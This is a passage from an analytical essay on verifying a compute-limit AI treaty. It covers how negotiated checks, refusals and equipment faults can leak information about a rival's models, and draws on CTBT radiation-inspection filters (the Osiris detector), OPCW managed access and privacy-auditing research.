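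Suppose a state suspects that its rival's main model matches the earlier 80-layer example, which took about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The state proposes a treaty limit of 4 × 10²⁴ operations for everyone. The resulting predicate passes the same-verdict test, because lowering the limit also shrinks the compliant set. The test compares a check with the rule, so it cannot detect a rule fitted to a rival's model.

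In this case, the leak happens during the negotiations. If the rival accepts 4 × 10²⁴ without much argument, its model probably fits. If it holds out for 5 × 10²⁴, its model may be a little larger than the other side thought. Several rounds of offers could narrow down the figure much as a series of adaptive questions would, without any inspection.

Delegations can protect themselves by agreeing at the start that the limit will be a power of ten. There are four powers of ten from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, so a delegation's preference reveals only a rough range. Delegations can also argue from public evidence about risk and keep figures for their own models out of their negotiators' briefing papers.

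A round number does not bring back the problem of fakes. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a developer that used 3.9 × 10²⁴ could use about 26 times as much, but that growth would be legal. A compute limit is also much easier to choose than a minimum mass of plutonium, which has to describe real warheads closely enough to exclude imitations. The limit only has to mark the point at which the parties think the danger begins, so it does not need to be close to the size of an existing model.

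The same conflict arises in setting a threshold below which inspectors can ignore a site. Scher and Thiergart explain that treaty drafters might want to exempt data centres too small for large training runs, but that better algorithms make small amounts of computing more capable, and developers can link several small sites into one large run. They conclude that conservative thresholds may be necessary. Lowering the threshold would make cheating harder to hide but subject more harmless sites to inspection.

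Tailoring the rules to each site can itself reveal which sites are sensitive. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a technical body coordinate different verification methods for different groups of chips, depending partly on their sensitivity for national security. This is a reasonable way to protect a military data centre, but if the other parties can see which sites get special treatment, they know which ones are worth spying on.

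### Three drafting rules

Three rules would keep many revealing predicates off a treaty list:

1. Each predicate must follow from an obligation in the treaty.
2. Each threshold must be the same for all parties.
3. Each party must accept the same check on itself.

The table applies them to four proposals from a state that wants to learn about a rival's model.

| Proposed predicate | Follows from an obligation? | Same for all? | Proposer accepts it too? |
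|---|---|---|---|
| Compute below 10²⁶, under a treaty limit of 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden width at most 8,192, under the same treaty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compute below 4 × 10²⁴ for the rival and 10²⁶ for the proposer, under a treaty that sets both limits | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden width at most 8,192, under a treaty that bans wider models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### Following from an obligation

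The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how a check can follow from an obligation. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts developed equipment to tell the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors needed that distinction to enforce the ban, but they had no similar reason to ask about the warheads' explosive power.

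The rule is weak when the obligation is vague. If a treaty requires only that models "not pose unacceptable risks", an inspector can argue that layer count, data mixture and training recipe all affect the risk. A party can also draft an obligation specifically to justify a question it wants to ask, as in the last row of the table. Negotiators should therefore ask what danger each obligation addresses and whether a less revealing measure would address it too. For example, a ban on wide models would be hard to defend if a compute limit addressed the same danger.

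Sometimes an honest answer would disclose a secret. Suppose a state wants to ban a particular training method because its own developers tried it and found it dangerous. The other side would learn from the proposal alone that the method is worth investigating. MacArthur, Hauck and Smith raise this problem about the reasons for choosing warhead attributes, and no drafting rule solves it. The state could propose a wider ban covering several methods, but that would also forbid some harmless ones.

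#### Common thresholds

A requirement for common thresholds would have ruled out the Trilateral Initiative's separate minimum mass for each facility, but not its ratio limit of 0.1. Such a requirement works best when the parties have similar holdings. Kane and colleagues note that weapon designs vary so much that a range wide enough for all of them could also include objects that are not weapons. A common minimum mass, for instance, has to be low enough to include the lightest genuine item in any party's arsenal.

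A common threshold can also target one party. If one state's largest runs use about 10²⁶ operations and the other's use 10²⁴, any limit between the two restricts only the first state, and everyone will know it.

Exemptions can also reintroduce tailored thresholds. A developer with a model above the new limit will want permission to keep it, and an exemption for "one model of up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations" would reveal roughly how much compute was used to train it. The treaty could instead exempt all runs that finished before a set date, which reveals nothing about their size.

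#### Accepting the same check

Arms reduction treaties are often reciprocal, so each country inspects the other. MacArthur, Hauck and Smith say that both countries must therefore consider how each proposed technique would affect them if it were used on them. A state has a good reason not to ask for its rival's hidden widths if it would then have to reveal its own.

This restraint disappears when the proposer has less to hide. If a state's leading developers publish their models' weights, anyone can already read the hidden width from the files, so the state loses nothing by accepting the check. A state with no large training runs also loses nothing. In the Trilateral Initiative, one of the three parties, the IAEA, had no warheads, so reciprocity could restrain only the other two. The same would be true of an international inspectorate under an AI treaty.

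Reciprocity also protects states better than it protects companies. Two governments might each accept exposing some of their own developers' secrets in order to learn about the other's models, and this would hurt the developers. A government that wants to avoid this could let its developers review the draft list and object to particular predicates before it signs.

Even when both sides have secrets, a verdict can be more useful to one side than the other. A developer that is behind could learn a better design from the leader's answers, while the leader might learn only that its rival uses an older one. Before accepting a check because it is mutual, a delegation should list what each side has already published and what each would learn from the other's verdicts. If one side would learn much more, the delegation should reject the check or ask for a version that every compliant run would pass.

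## Fixing the list and enforcing it on the inspection equipment

An agreed list of checks protects the Prover only if the inspection equipment runs no other checks. Engineers have worked on one version of this problem since the 1990s, for inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions. Inspectors looking for evidence of an underground test would search for radioactive material that had leaked to the surface. A detector sensitive enough to find it would also pick up other radioactive material nearby, some of which the host country might have good reason to keep secret.

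### What paragraph 89(b) allows

The treaty deals with this in Part II of its Protocol, published by CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing the inspections. Paragraph 89 gives the inspected state the right to protect confidential information unrelated to the inspection. Under 89(b), the state may insist that radiation measurements show only the "presence or absence" of the particular kinds of radiation, at particular energies, that inspectors need to look for. Paragraph 89(c) allows a similar restriction on the analysis of samples.

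Both restrictions apply only if the host chooses to use them. *Scenarios and Spectra Set for CTBT OSI Information Barrier Testing* (Warren and Milbrath, 2017) says the treaty "limits" the measurements, a convenient shorthand that leaves out the host's choice. *Evaluation of Gamma-Ray Spectroscopy Software for On-Site Inspection* (Milbrath, Jordan and colleagues) says more accurately that measurements "may be limited". Because the restrictions are optional, a host that uses them at only one place marks it as sensitive, much as special rules for a military data centre would. An AI treaty could avoid this by applying the same restriction to every Prover and every check.

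The Protocol also limits what inspectors may do. Paragraph 69 lists the techniques they may use, from photography to drilling, and paragraph 70 phases these in, allowing drilling only after the treaty's Executive Council approves it. Paragraph 60 forbids inspectors to seek or record information that is "clearly unrelated" to the inspection. Under paragraph 61, the host may watch everything they do, examine every measurement and keep copies. These rules depend on people following them, and the two sides could easily disagree about what is clearly unrelated. An instrument that can show only agreed results reduces the room for such disputes.

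### From a legal phrase to 17 isotopes

A detector can't apply a phrase like "relevant to the purpose of the inspection", so the parties had to turn it into a list of isotopes (variants of chemical elements). Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays with characteristic energies, which means the list also specifies the energies a detector should look for.

In *Initial recommendations for restricting gamma-ray spectrometry measurements of radionuclides for on-site inspections*, Kreek, Buckley and Wild (1998) worked from an early American list of seven solid isotopes, including decay products, and some xenon and argon gases. Working Group B of the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission later agreed on 17 isotopes for gamma-ray measurements: barium-140, cerium-141, cerium-144, caesium-134, caesium-137, iodine-131, iodine-132, lanthanum-140, molybdenum-99, niobium-95, neodymium-147, praseodymium-144,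 rhodium-106, ruthenium-103, technetium-99m, tellurium-132 and zirconium-95. The later list includes all seven of the earlier solids but not uranium or plutonium, so a detector restricted to it cannot show inspectors whether either metal is present.

Kreek and colleagues describe two ways to enforce such a list. The equipment can record the complete gamma-ray spectrum and report only the agreed isotopes, or it can record only the relevant parts of the spectrum. Warren and Milbrath consider the second method less intrusive, because the equipment would never record the full spectrum, but less likely to be feasible. As of 2017, nobody had tested how well this method worked.

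Early attempts to buy detectors that enforced the list went badly. For a practice inspection in 2008, the CTBTO had handheld detectors with a "limited nuclide identification" setting that users could turn on or off. According to Warren and Milbrath, the restriction led to caesium-137 being misread as iodine-132, because the two isotopes' strongest gamma rays are only 6 kiloelectronvolts (keV) apart. This could be a serious mistake in a real inspection. Caesium-137 from old nuclear tests is still in the soil, but iodine-132 decays within hours and its parent, tellurium-132, within weeks, so finding iodine-132 would suggest recent nuclear activity. Warren and Milbrath blame incomplete work by the suppliers and add that leaving common background and calibration sources off the approved list made correct identification harder.

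### What Osiris shows and hides

Three American national laboratories developed a more carefully designed instrument called Osiris. *Osiris Validation & Verification Report* (Caffrey, Krebs and Wharton, 2019) describes a germanium detector connected to a rugged laptop. The detector measures the complete spectrum. The software finds the peaks, identifies their isotopes, and passes information about the 17 agreed isotopes through a filter to the screen, which updates every ten seconds. The inspector never sees the spectrum, even while calibrating the instrument.

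Osiris encrypts the spectrum before saving it to the laptop. The decryption key belongs on a separate computer that does not travel to the inspection site. An ordinary model of the detector also keeps the last spectrum in its own memory, even when the power is off. The manufacturer modified the Osiris version to erase this memory whenever someone unplugs the cable to the laptop.

This is a strong filter, but it lets through much more than presence or absence:

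| What Osiris reports | More than presence or absence? |
|---|---|
| Whether it detected each of the 17 isotopes | No |
| Number of gamma rays counted in each isotope's strongest peak | Yes |
| Radioactivity of each detected isotope, in becquerels | Yes |
| Ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 | Yes |
| Data on potassium-40, lead-214 and thorium-228 | Yes, and they are not on the list |

The last row covers natural isotopes, which Osiris shows so that users can tell the detector is working. Osiris also saves an unencrypted summary of every measurement, with figures for all 17 isotopes, detected or not. The summary from one simulated reactor accident lists molybdenum-99 as not detected but still gives a count of 43.5 ± 16.8 for one of its peaks.

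The radioactivity figure comes from a simple formula:

A = N / (T × p × η)

where N is the number of counts in a peak, T the measuring time, p the share of decays that produce that gamma ray, and η the share of those gamma rays that the detector registers. For caesium-137, p is about 0.85. If the detector registers one in a thousand, 1,000 counts in 1,000 seconds mean roughly 1,200 becquerels.

The designers had a good reason to include quantities. Fission products come from reactors as well as bombs, and Warren and Milbrath explain that inspectors need ratios between isotopes to identify the source. A nuclear explosion produces almost no caesium-134, so its caesium ratio is about zero, while the ratio for the Chernobyl accident was about 0.50. The treaty mentions ratios of fission products in an annex on screening data from its permanent monitoring stations, but 89(b) covers inspections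 on the ground and refers only to presence or absence.

A host that insisted on the exact wording of 89(b) could therefore object to the standard Osiris display. The developers could add a simpler display without much difficulty, but the inspectors would lose the ratios. As a compromise, the software could calculate each ratio internally and report only whether it is consistent with an explosion. This would also protect the host better, because exact ratios can distinguish one legal source from another. For example, a sample of reactor fuel that Caffrey and colleagues use for testing has a caesium ratio of about 0.75, compared with Chernobyl's 0.50, and neither is evidence of a bomb test.

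Even a strict yes or no for each isotope would fail the same-verdict test. The scenarios used to test Osiris include five legal sources of radioactivity: old test sites, two kinds of reactor accident, waste from reprocessing spent fuel, and waste from making medical or industrial isotopes. These leave different mixtures of isotopes, so an inspector can learn something about a legal site from the display. Osiris cannot give a simple verdict on compliance because that takes expert judgement about the whole mixture. Compliance with a compute limit is much easier to reduce to a simple verdict, since a program can do the comparison without revealing any intermediate numbers.

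### How well the filter performs

Caffrey and colleagues report many tests of Osiris's accuracy. Two laboratories simulated 100 spectra from nine scenarios, four of which were nuclear explosions. Osiris identified the agreed isotopes correctly at least 95% of the time, judged against an experienced analyst who could see the full spectra. Its peak measurements averaged 0.969 times those of a standard commercial program, with a spread of 0.077. On seven spectra from real reactor fuel, the average ratio was 0.995.

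Proper calibration should now prevent confusion between caesium-137 and iodine-132. An error of 0.9% in the energy scale would be enough to cause it, but Osiris was accurate to 0.012% after 100 seconds of calibration. In outdoor tests lasting a month, the calibration stayed within 0.113 keV. At the former Nevada Test Site, two Osiris systems detected zirconium-95 and niobium-95 from a small source in two places, one with 15 times the background radiation of the other.

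There is less evidence on secrecy. The testers tried to open encrypted files with three ordinary analysis programs, then changed the file extensions and tried again, and every attempt failed. This shows that the encryption was switched on, but an intelligence agency would try something more sophisticated. The instructions for checking a new instrument also cover the memory erasure and include removing any other data-collection program from the laptop before it goes into the field. Such a program could bypass the filter by reading the full spectrum straight from the detector.

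A host would also want to test the filter with a radioactive source that is *not* on the list. If anything on the screen or in the summary file changed by more than random variation, the filter would be leaking.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

Osiris has never been used in a real treaty inspection because there have not been any. A state can request one only after the treaty enters into force, which had still not happened thirty years after President Clinton signed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (September 2026). In July, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the United States, Russia, China and some other nuclear-armed states still refuse to, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear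 weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

The CTBTO does hold large exercises. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes one scheduled for 10 October to 20 November, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. It follows exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Caffrey and colleagues heard that an Osiris detector sent to Jordan performed well.

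It is unclear whether inspectors would use Osiris in a real case. *OSI Radionuclide Techniques readiness to support the On-Site Inspection Team Functionality*, a poster by Nadalut, Fiserova and colleagues at the CTBTO, describes portable germanium detectors that are ready for use, but it mentions neither Osiris nor any restriction on what the detectors show. This is weak evidence, since a poster leaves out a lot. Still, agreeing on a list and building an instrument do not guarantee that inspectors will carry that instrument.

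### The restricted mode in chemical inspections

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects ordinary chemical plants, among other sites. Its main instrument separates a sample into its components and records a mass spectrum, a pattern of fragment masses, for each one. Software identifies each chemical by comparing its pattern with a library of known patterns. With a large commercial library, inspectors could therefore learn a company's ingredients, by-products and perhaps part of its manufacturing process.

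According to an undated poster by a chemist at the OPCW Laboratory, some companies require a "restricted" mode to protect trade secrets. In this mode, inspectors cannot compare a sample with general libraries such as those from NIST and Wiley, as they can in the normal mode. For routine inspections, the OPCW uses its own database of more than 5,000 compounds to establish whether chemicals covered by the treaty are present. The poster does not describe what appears on the screen in restricted mode, so inspectors may see more than a yes or no.

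Restricting inspectors to the database can leave some chemicals unidentified. The poster warns that the database may not contain the chemical a plant is making, even if the treaty covers it. A general library might help identify such a chemical, but inspectors cannot use one in restricted mode. The OPCW reduces this problem by updating its database every year. The poster also acknowledges that the mode can prevent chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample.

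An AI treaty would face the same problem if it checked training data against a list of forbidden material. A Prover could train on a forbidden document that nobody had added to the list, and the data would pass the check. A compute limit does not have this gap because it does not require a list of everything that might break the rule.

The OPCW's practice of sharing samples with the inspected state is also worth copying. Inspectors divide each sample into eight portions. They give one to the state as a reference, set aside two for analysis on site and keep five in reserve for outside laboratories. If the OPCW sends a sample away, at least two laboratories must analyse it. The state can therefore examine the same material as the inspectors instead of relying on their word. In an AI check, the Prover already has the files, so it can do the same by running the agreed program on them itself.

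### Fixing a compute check

A compute treaty needs the same translation from legal wording to working equipment:

| Stage | Test-ban inspection | Compute treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wording | Radiation relevant to the inspection | No training run may use 10²⁶ operations or more |
| Agreed list | 17 isotopes | Total compute is below 10²⁶ |
| Technical settings | Gamma-ray energies, detection threshold | The 6 and the 12 in the formula, the method of counting tokens |
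| Output | Detections, counts, radioactivity, ratios | PASS or FAIL |

Changing the technical settings can change what a check reveals without changing the agreed list. In 2015, the Osiris developers made the software work with more than one library of gamma-ray energies. If someone replaced the energy for neodymium-147 with one that plutonium emits, the screen would still show the same 17 names, but the result under neodymium-147 would be about plutonium. Replacing the 6 in the compute formula with 154 would likewise change what the check reveals while leaving the list the same.

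The parties should therefore fix everything that affects the result. They should start by publishing it all, including the source code, the build tools, every constant, any test material and the exact output format. Both sides can then build the program independently and confirm that their files are identical.

Secret test questions, like those that Baker and colleagues consider, cannot be published in advance. The Verifier could publish a fingerprint of the questions and reveal them later. This would prevent the Verifier from replacing them after learning more about the model, but the Prover would still be approving questions it had not read. A better arrangement is for both sides to approve a very large pool of questions and select a few at random for each check.

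Next, the parties compute one fingerprint for the complete package:

package = H( H(code) ‖ H(build tools) ‖ H(settings) ‖ H(test material) ‖ H(output format) )

As before, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the pieces. Changing a single digit in the settings would change the fingerprint. Osiris computes a fingerprint of each measured spectrum, which can show whether someone altered the data, but a treaty check also needs a fingerprint of the question being asked.

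Both parties then sign the package. A small device, or gate, loads the program only if these conditions hold:

```
run only if
    fingerprint(loaded_files) == package
    and prover_signed(package, commitment)
    and verifier_signed(package, commitment)
```

The signatures include the commitment the Prover made before training, so nobody can reuse approval for one training run to check another. The gate is simple enough to run on a small, specialised device with a design that experts can check mathematically, even if the program it admits needs a powerful AI chip.

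The gate would enforce the "mutually approved code" that Scher and Thiergart propose for testing finished models. They wrote their survey at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Summary*, an informal account of the survey, says a Verifier could also require proof that the model under test is the one the developer trained or released. This would expose a Prover that submitted a weaker model. Like Baker and colleagues, MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough.

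### When neither side trusts the other's chips

Signatures are only as reliable as the machine that checks them. If the Verifier supplies the machine, it could secretly be built to ignore the signatures and run something else. If the Prover supplies it, the Verifier has no reason to believe the result. Nobody has a dependable way to prove to a rival that a complex chip contains no hidden functions.

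A low-trust design does not need a chip that both sides trust. Each side installs its own machine in a sealed room at the Prover's site, and both machines run the signed program on the same files. Each side can also separate the gate from the fast chip that does the heavy calculation. The gate gives the fast chip the inputs but not the expected answer, so a compromised chip cannot just return the answer the Prover claimed.

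The Prover then has to control everything that leaves the room. The Verifier's machine sends its result through an optical fibre, and a splitter copies the light to the Prover. The Prover compares the message with its own result before anything goes further. The splitter has no electronics, so both sides can inspect it. Requests from the Verifier come in through a separate one-way link.

A correct message could still carry hidden information in its timing or in slight variations in the light. To remove this, the Prover receives the message and resends it with its own transmitter at an agreed time. Another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the Verifier's machine, so the Verifier can check that the Prover didn't change the message. Each side can therefore check the other without trusting the other's equipment.

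The two machines have to produce exactly the same output for this to work. A compute check can do this easily by using whole-number arithmetic. If the machines re-run part of the training, the Prover also has to record the details that determine the order of the calculations, such as how many examples the chips processed together.

The output should also be as small as the treaty allows. For a compute limit, it is one of two fixed messages of equal length, PASS or FAIL. If the parties expect disputes about individual files, they might agree to let the machines also release the fingerprints of files that failed. This identifies the files for a later investigation without revealing their contents, although the number of fingerprints would reveal information about the Prover.

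### Substituted questions and extra output

The safeguards protect against a Verifier that replaces the agreed question with another, and against one that asks the agreed question but gets more than the agreed answer.

| Safeguard | Does it stop a substituted question? | Does it stop extra output? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the code and settings | No, but reviewers can see what both sides agreed | No |
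| Fingerprinting the package | Only if a trusted machine compares the fingerprint before each run | No |
| Requiring both signatures | Yes, if the Prover can trust the machine that checks them | No |
| Prover recomputes and observes the output | Only when the two questions have different answers | Yes, for the visible message |
| Fixed format, resent by the Prover at a fixed time | No | Yes, including hidden signals in the light or timing |

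The fourth row describes a weakness in the low-trust design. Suppose the Verifier's machine ignores the signed compute check and secretly tests whether the hidden width is at most 8,192. The Prover's run is compliant, so its own machine returns PASS. If the width is 8,192 or less, the Verifier's machine also returns PASS, and the Verifier learns this limit on the width without causing a mismatch. If the model is wider, the Verifier's machine returns FAIL. The Prover notices the mismatch and blocks the message, but the Verifier can infer the answer from the missing result.

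Comparing the outputs therefore limits the leak to about one bit per run and makes the Verifier's machine suspect when the outputs differ, but it doesn't prevent the substitution. Similarly, with the AND predicate described earlier, a Verifier could learn that a model was wide only by failing an honest Prover. The Verifier might blame a hardware fault for the mismatch, so the parties also need rules for deliberate faults.

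The Prover can reduce the danger by limiting what the Verifier's machine receives, much as a test-ban detector could record only part of the spectrum. A compute check needs the number of layers, the hidden width and the number of tokens, but not the optimiser or the learning settings. If the Prover commits to these fields separately, it can supply only the ones the check needs, and the Verifier cannot use the machine to learn about the others. This does not protect the hidden width, because the calculation needs it.

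Zero-knowledge proofs protect secrets better where they are practical, because the Verifier's equipment never handles the secret files. The Verifier also cannot substitute a question on its own, because the Prover would have to produce a proof for the new program.

None of these safeguards would catch an improper question, such as the one hidden in the 154, once both sides had signed it.

### Records that outlast the check

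Osiris encrypts its full spectra instead of deleting them. Anyone who later gets the files and the private key can look for any isotope, including those the filter hid during the inspection. Controlling that key is therefore as important to the host as the list of 17 isotopes.

An AI treaty should leave the original files with the Prover and give the Verifier only fingerprints, which are enough to support a check months later. Keeping old records helps enforcement because newer software may detect a trick that earlier checks missed.

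The same flexibility would let a Verifier ask new questions about old training runs. The gate should treat every new program, setting or set of instructions for an AI agent as a new package, and block it until both parties have reviewed and signed it.

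## Handling refusals, failed runs and repeated checks

The gate loads nothing without the Prover's signature, so the Prover can block an improper check by refusing to sign. But the Verifier sees the refusal and may learn as much from it as from the check's result. A crash can reveal the same information. An ordinary check can too, if someone runs it on several models in a row or several governments compare their results.

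### A refusal can be an answer

Suppose a Verifier proposes the predicate "hidden width is above 16,384", and the Prover refuses only when the answer would give away something valuable. The Prover would answer if its width were 8,192 but refuse if it were 20,480, so a Verifier who knows this policy can infer from a refusal that the width is above 16,384.

| Prover's policy | Response at width 8,192 | Response at width 20,480 | Can the Verifier tell them apart? |
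|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse only if the answer is yes | No | Refusal | Yes |
| Always refuse this question | Refusal | Refusal | No |

The selective policy is useless against a Verifier that has worked it out, and adding some random refusals doesn't help much. Of the 225 candidate widths used earlier, 128 are above 16,384. If developers with narrower models also refuse one time in five, a refusal still raises the probability that the width is above 16,384 from 57% to 87%, and a "no" still rules out the wider models.

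Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim studied the same problem in databases of personal information in *Simulatable auditing* (2005), whose 2013 journal version is titled *Denials leak information*. People send queries one at a time, and an auditor either gives the true answer or denies the query. Researchers already had methods for offline auditing, in which the auditor takes a finished list of queries and answers and determines whether they exposed anybody. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe this as detecting privacy breaches "after the fact". Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that running the same test on each new query before answering it is unsafe, because the denials can leak information.

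Suppose three employees received bonuses totalling $30,000, and the auditor has already disclosed the total. Someone now asks for the largest bonus, which must be at least $10,000. If it is more than that, the answer doesn't show what any particular employee received, so the auditor gives it. If it is exactly $10,000, the answer would reveal that all three employees received that amount, so the auditor denies the query. But the denial reveals the same thing, because the auditor denies the query only in this case.

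In simulatable auditing, the decision to deny a query depends only on the queries and the earlier answers, never on the secret data. One simple way to do this is to consider every set of data that fits the earlier answers and deny the query if a truthful reply would expose someone in any of them. The auditor would therefore always refuse to disclose the largest bonus after disclosing the total. The person asking could have predicted the denial by running (or "simulating") the auditor's test themselves, so it reveals nothing new.

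The drawback is that the auditor refuses many queries that would have been harmless for the actual data. Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that the approach can work for queries about maximums, and for sums under a different definition of privacy. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* later proposed a mechanism for mixed queries, including sums, maximums and minimums.

#### Applying the rule to hidden width

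The protection depends on what counts as exposure. Under the classical definition, an auditor refuses only questions whose answers would reveal a secret value completely. It would allow "Is the hidden width above 16,384?" because at least 97 candidates remain whatever the answer. In the earlier search for a width of 8,192, the auditor would allow the first seven questions and refuse only the eighth, when the Verifier has already narrowed the width to two candidates.

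Kenthapadi and colleagues also consider partial exposure. Their stricter definition requires that the answers not greatly change the probability that the secret lies in any small interval. A "no" to the question about 16,384 reduces the probability of every width above that figure to zero, so an auditor using this definition would refuse the question.

A treaty can use the simpler rule of refusing every predicate that fails the same-verdict test. The Prover's reviewers don't need to know the real width to apply this rule, and ideally they shouldn't know it. If a delegation says it must consult its engineers and refuses two weeks later, the other side will infer that the refusal depended on the real width.

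The Prover also has to be consistent about which questions it refuses. If it once allowed "hidden width is above 30,000" because none of its models came close, and later refuses the same question, the Verifier can guess that one of its models now does. The safest time to decide whether to allow a question is before training, when the developer may not have chosen a width yet.

### Refusing in order to hide a violation

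A developer that broke the compute limit has a reason to refuse the compute check. Shavit's approach addresses this by treating a refusal as a sign of guilt, but it also lets a Verifier make an honest Prover choose between answering an improper question and looking guilty.

The treaty can avoid this by distinguishing between proposed checks and agreed ones. If Provers refuse every proposed predicate that fails the same-verdict test, cheats and honest developers refuse the same predicates, so a refusal is not evidence of cheating. But this is fair to the Verifier only if the treaty's list of agreed checks includes at least one workable check for every obligation. The Prover has already agreed to the listed checks, so it should need a good reason not to run one.

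#### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules, called managed access, for a host with a good reason to limit an inspection. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The convention's text, published by the OPCW, requires the host to allow the greatest degree of access it can, but the host may protect national security and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. It can cover equipment, log off computers, or limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. It can also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them.

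A host that withholds something must make "every reasonable effort to provide alternative means" of resolving the concern behind the inspection. For example, it might partly uncover a piece of equipment or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The convention also forbids the host from using these protections to hide a violation. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive procedures they consider acceptable, and they may not keep irrelevant material.

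The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms facing inspection, advises using managed access sparingly. Routine use would cause suspicion and lead to more requests for information, and the firm would still have to show that it complied. If inspectors cannot see enough of a site or its records, they may record an "uncertainty". Such a finding is very rare, but it suggests to every member that the inspected state is breaking the treaty. A British firm that denies inspectors enough access can also face prosecution.

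It is hard to say how well these rules would work against a determined host, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the UK government. Managed access is also available in routine inspections of many ordinary chemical plants, but the firms there usually want to cooperate.

#### An alternative to the width question

The duty to offer an alternative would suit an AI treaty, provided that the alternative has to address the Verifier's concern but not answer the exact question. Suppose a Verifier suspects that the Prover exceeded the compute limit and asks whether the hidden width of the Prover's model is above 16,384. By the usual rule of thumb, training an 80-layer model of exactly that width on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the limit of 10²⁶, so knowing the width would not settle whether the Prover exceeded it. The Prover can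 refuse the question and offer the agreed compute check instead, which settles the matter without revealing the width.

The choice of alternative can leak information as well. If a treaty normally requires a zero-knowledge proof, a developer that asks for a re-run in a secure evaluation environment reveals that the standard checker probably doesn't support its design. The treaty could let every Prover choose either method without giving a reason. Developers with ordinary models might then choose a re-run because it was cheaper, so the choice would reveal much less.

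If the Prover accepts neither the agreed check nor an agreed alternative by the deadline, the parties need something like the OPCW's "uncertainty" finding, with consequences they settled in advance. For challenge inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host to provide access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. An AI treaty without a deadline would let a violator negotiate over alternatives indefinitely.

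### Crashes and deliberate faults

A check can also end without a result because something breaks. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, distinguishes three ways this can happen in a design where each side runs its own machine:

- The Prover's data is missing or doesn't match its commitment. The Prover has failed the check.
- A re-run doesn't reproduce the committed output. The Prover may have lied about the computation or its settings, or there may be a technical problem, so the parties investigate.
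- The two sides' machines disagree. No result leaves the room, and the parties investigate.

A Verifier could exploit the last of these by building a machine that malfunctions when the hidden width is above 16,384. Cankaya notes that a deliberate fault can leak one bit per event, and recommends that the parties agree on an acceptable fault rate and treat anything above it as suspicious. The paper does not specify what the rate should be or what an investigation would involve.

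#### A yearly allowance

Suppose the parties run 200 checks a year on the same model, and testing shows that equipment faults cause 1% of checks to fail even when no one cheats. They would expect two faults a year, but chance alone will often produce more. The table compares three allowances for faults.

| Faults allowed per year | Chance that honest equipment exceeds it | Most a Verifier could learn without exceeding it |
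|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 32% | 14.3 bits |
| 5 | 1.6% | 31.3 bits |

An allowance of five faults looks reasonable because honest equipment would exceed it only about once in 60 years, but it could leak up to 31.3 bits. The last column is much higher than one bit per fault because the Verifier also learns from *which* checks fail, and there are about 2.6 billion (2^31.3) ways to place up to five faults among 200 checks. Even one fault could reveal the exact width for most of the 225 candidates. The Verifier would number the candidates in advance and have its machine crash on check 33 if the width is candidate 33.

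These figures are upper limits because they assume that the machine can count the checks and that no honest faults corrupt the message. The Prover can make counting harder by erasing the machine's memory before each check and leaving dates and serial numbers out of its input. The machine could still identify the check from a random seed used to choose samples, but a plain compute check doesn't need a seed.

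Automatic retries would help more. After a fault, both machines run the check again, up to three runs in total, and the Prover releases the result at a fixed time whether or not there was a retry. If faults are independent and each run has a 1% chance of one, all three runs fail only once in a million checks. A machine with a hidden condition on width would fail every time. The parties could then set the allowance at zero and investigate any triple failure.

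Real faults are not always independent. For example, a software bug may crash the program every time it handles a certain kind of model. Such a crash leaks information just as a false alarm does, so the parties should fix the bug and not count it against the allowance.

An investigation should begin by testing the equipment, without examining the Prover's files. The Prover can run the suspect machine on invented specifications with many different widths. If the machine crashes only at widths above 16,384, the Prover has strong evidence of tampering or a serious bug. The Prover should keep the machine in the sealed room during these tests so that the Verifier cannot recover anything stored on it.

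#### When the Prover causes the fault

A Prover that expects to fail can also interrupt a check, perhaps by cutting the power. Suppose 1% of its training steps are false and the Verifier samples 100 at random. The sample has a 37% chance of missing every false step. If the Prover can see the sample and abort the check up to twice, getting a new sample each time, its chance of escaping detection rises to 75%. The parties should therefore repeat an interrupted check on the same committed files and the same sample. If the Prover still can't complete it, the case should go through the procedure for refusals.

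The parties should also count faults per year rather than as a percentage of checks. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day. At a million checks a day, even a fault rate of one in a million would allow 365 faults a year. Each fault could convey about 20 bits if the Verifier saw which check had failed. Releasing a single combined result for each day would hide which check it was.

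### The same check on every new model

Repeating a check can reveal when a developer changed its methods. Suppose a treaty unwisely includes the predicate "hidden width is at least 16,384", and the Verifier runs it on a new model every quarter. Three failures followed by a pass would show that the developer crossed the threshold between the third model and the fourth. A rival could compare the timing of that change with the developer's hiring, chip purchases or product launches.

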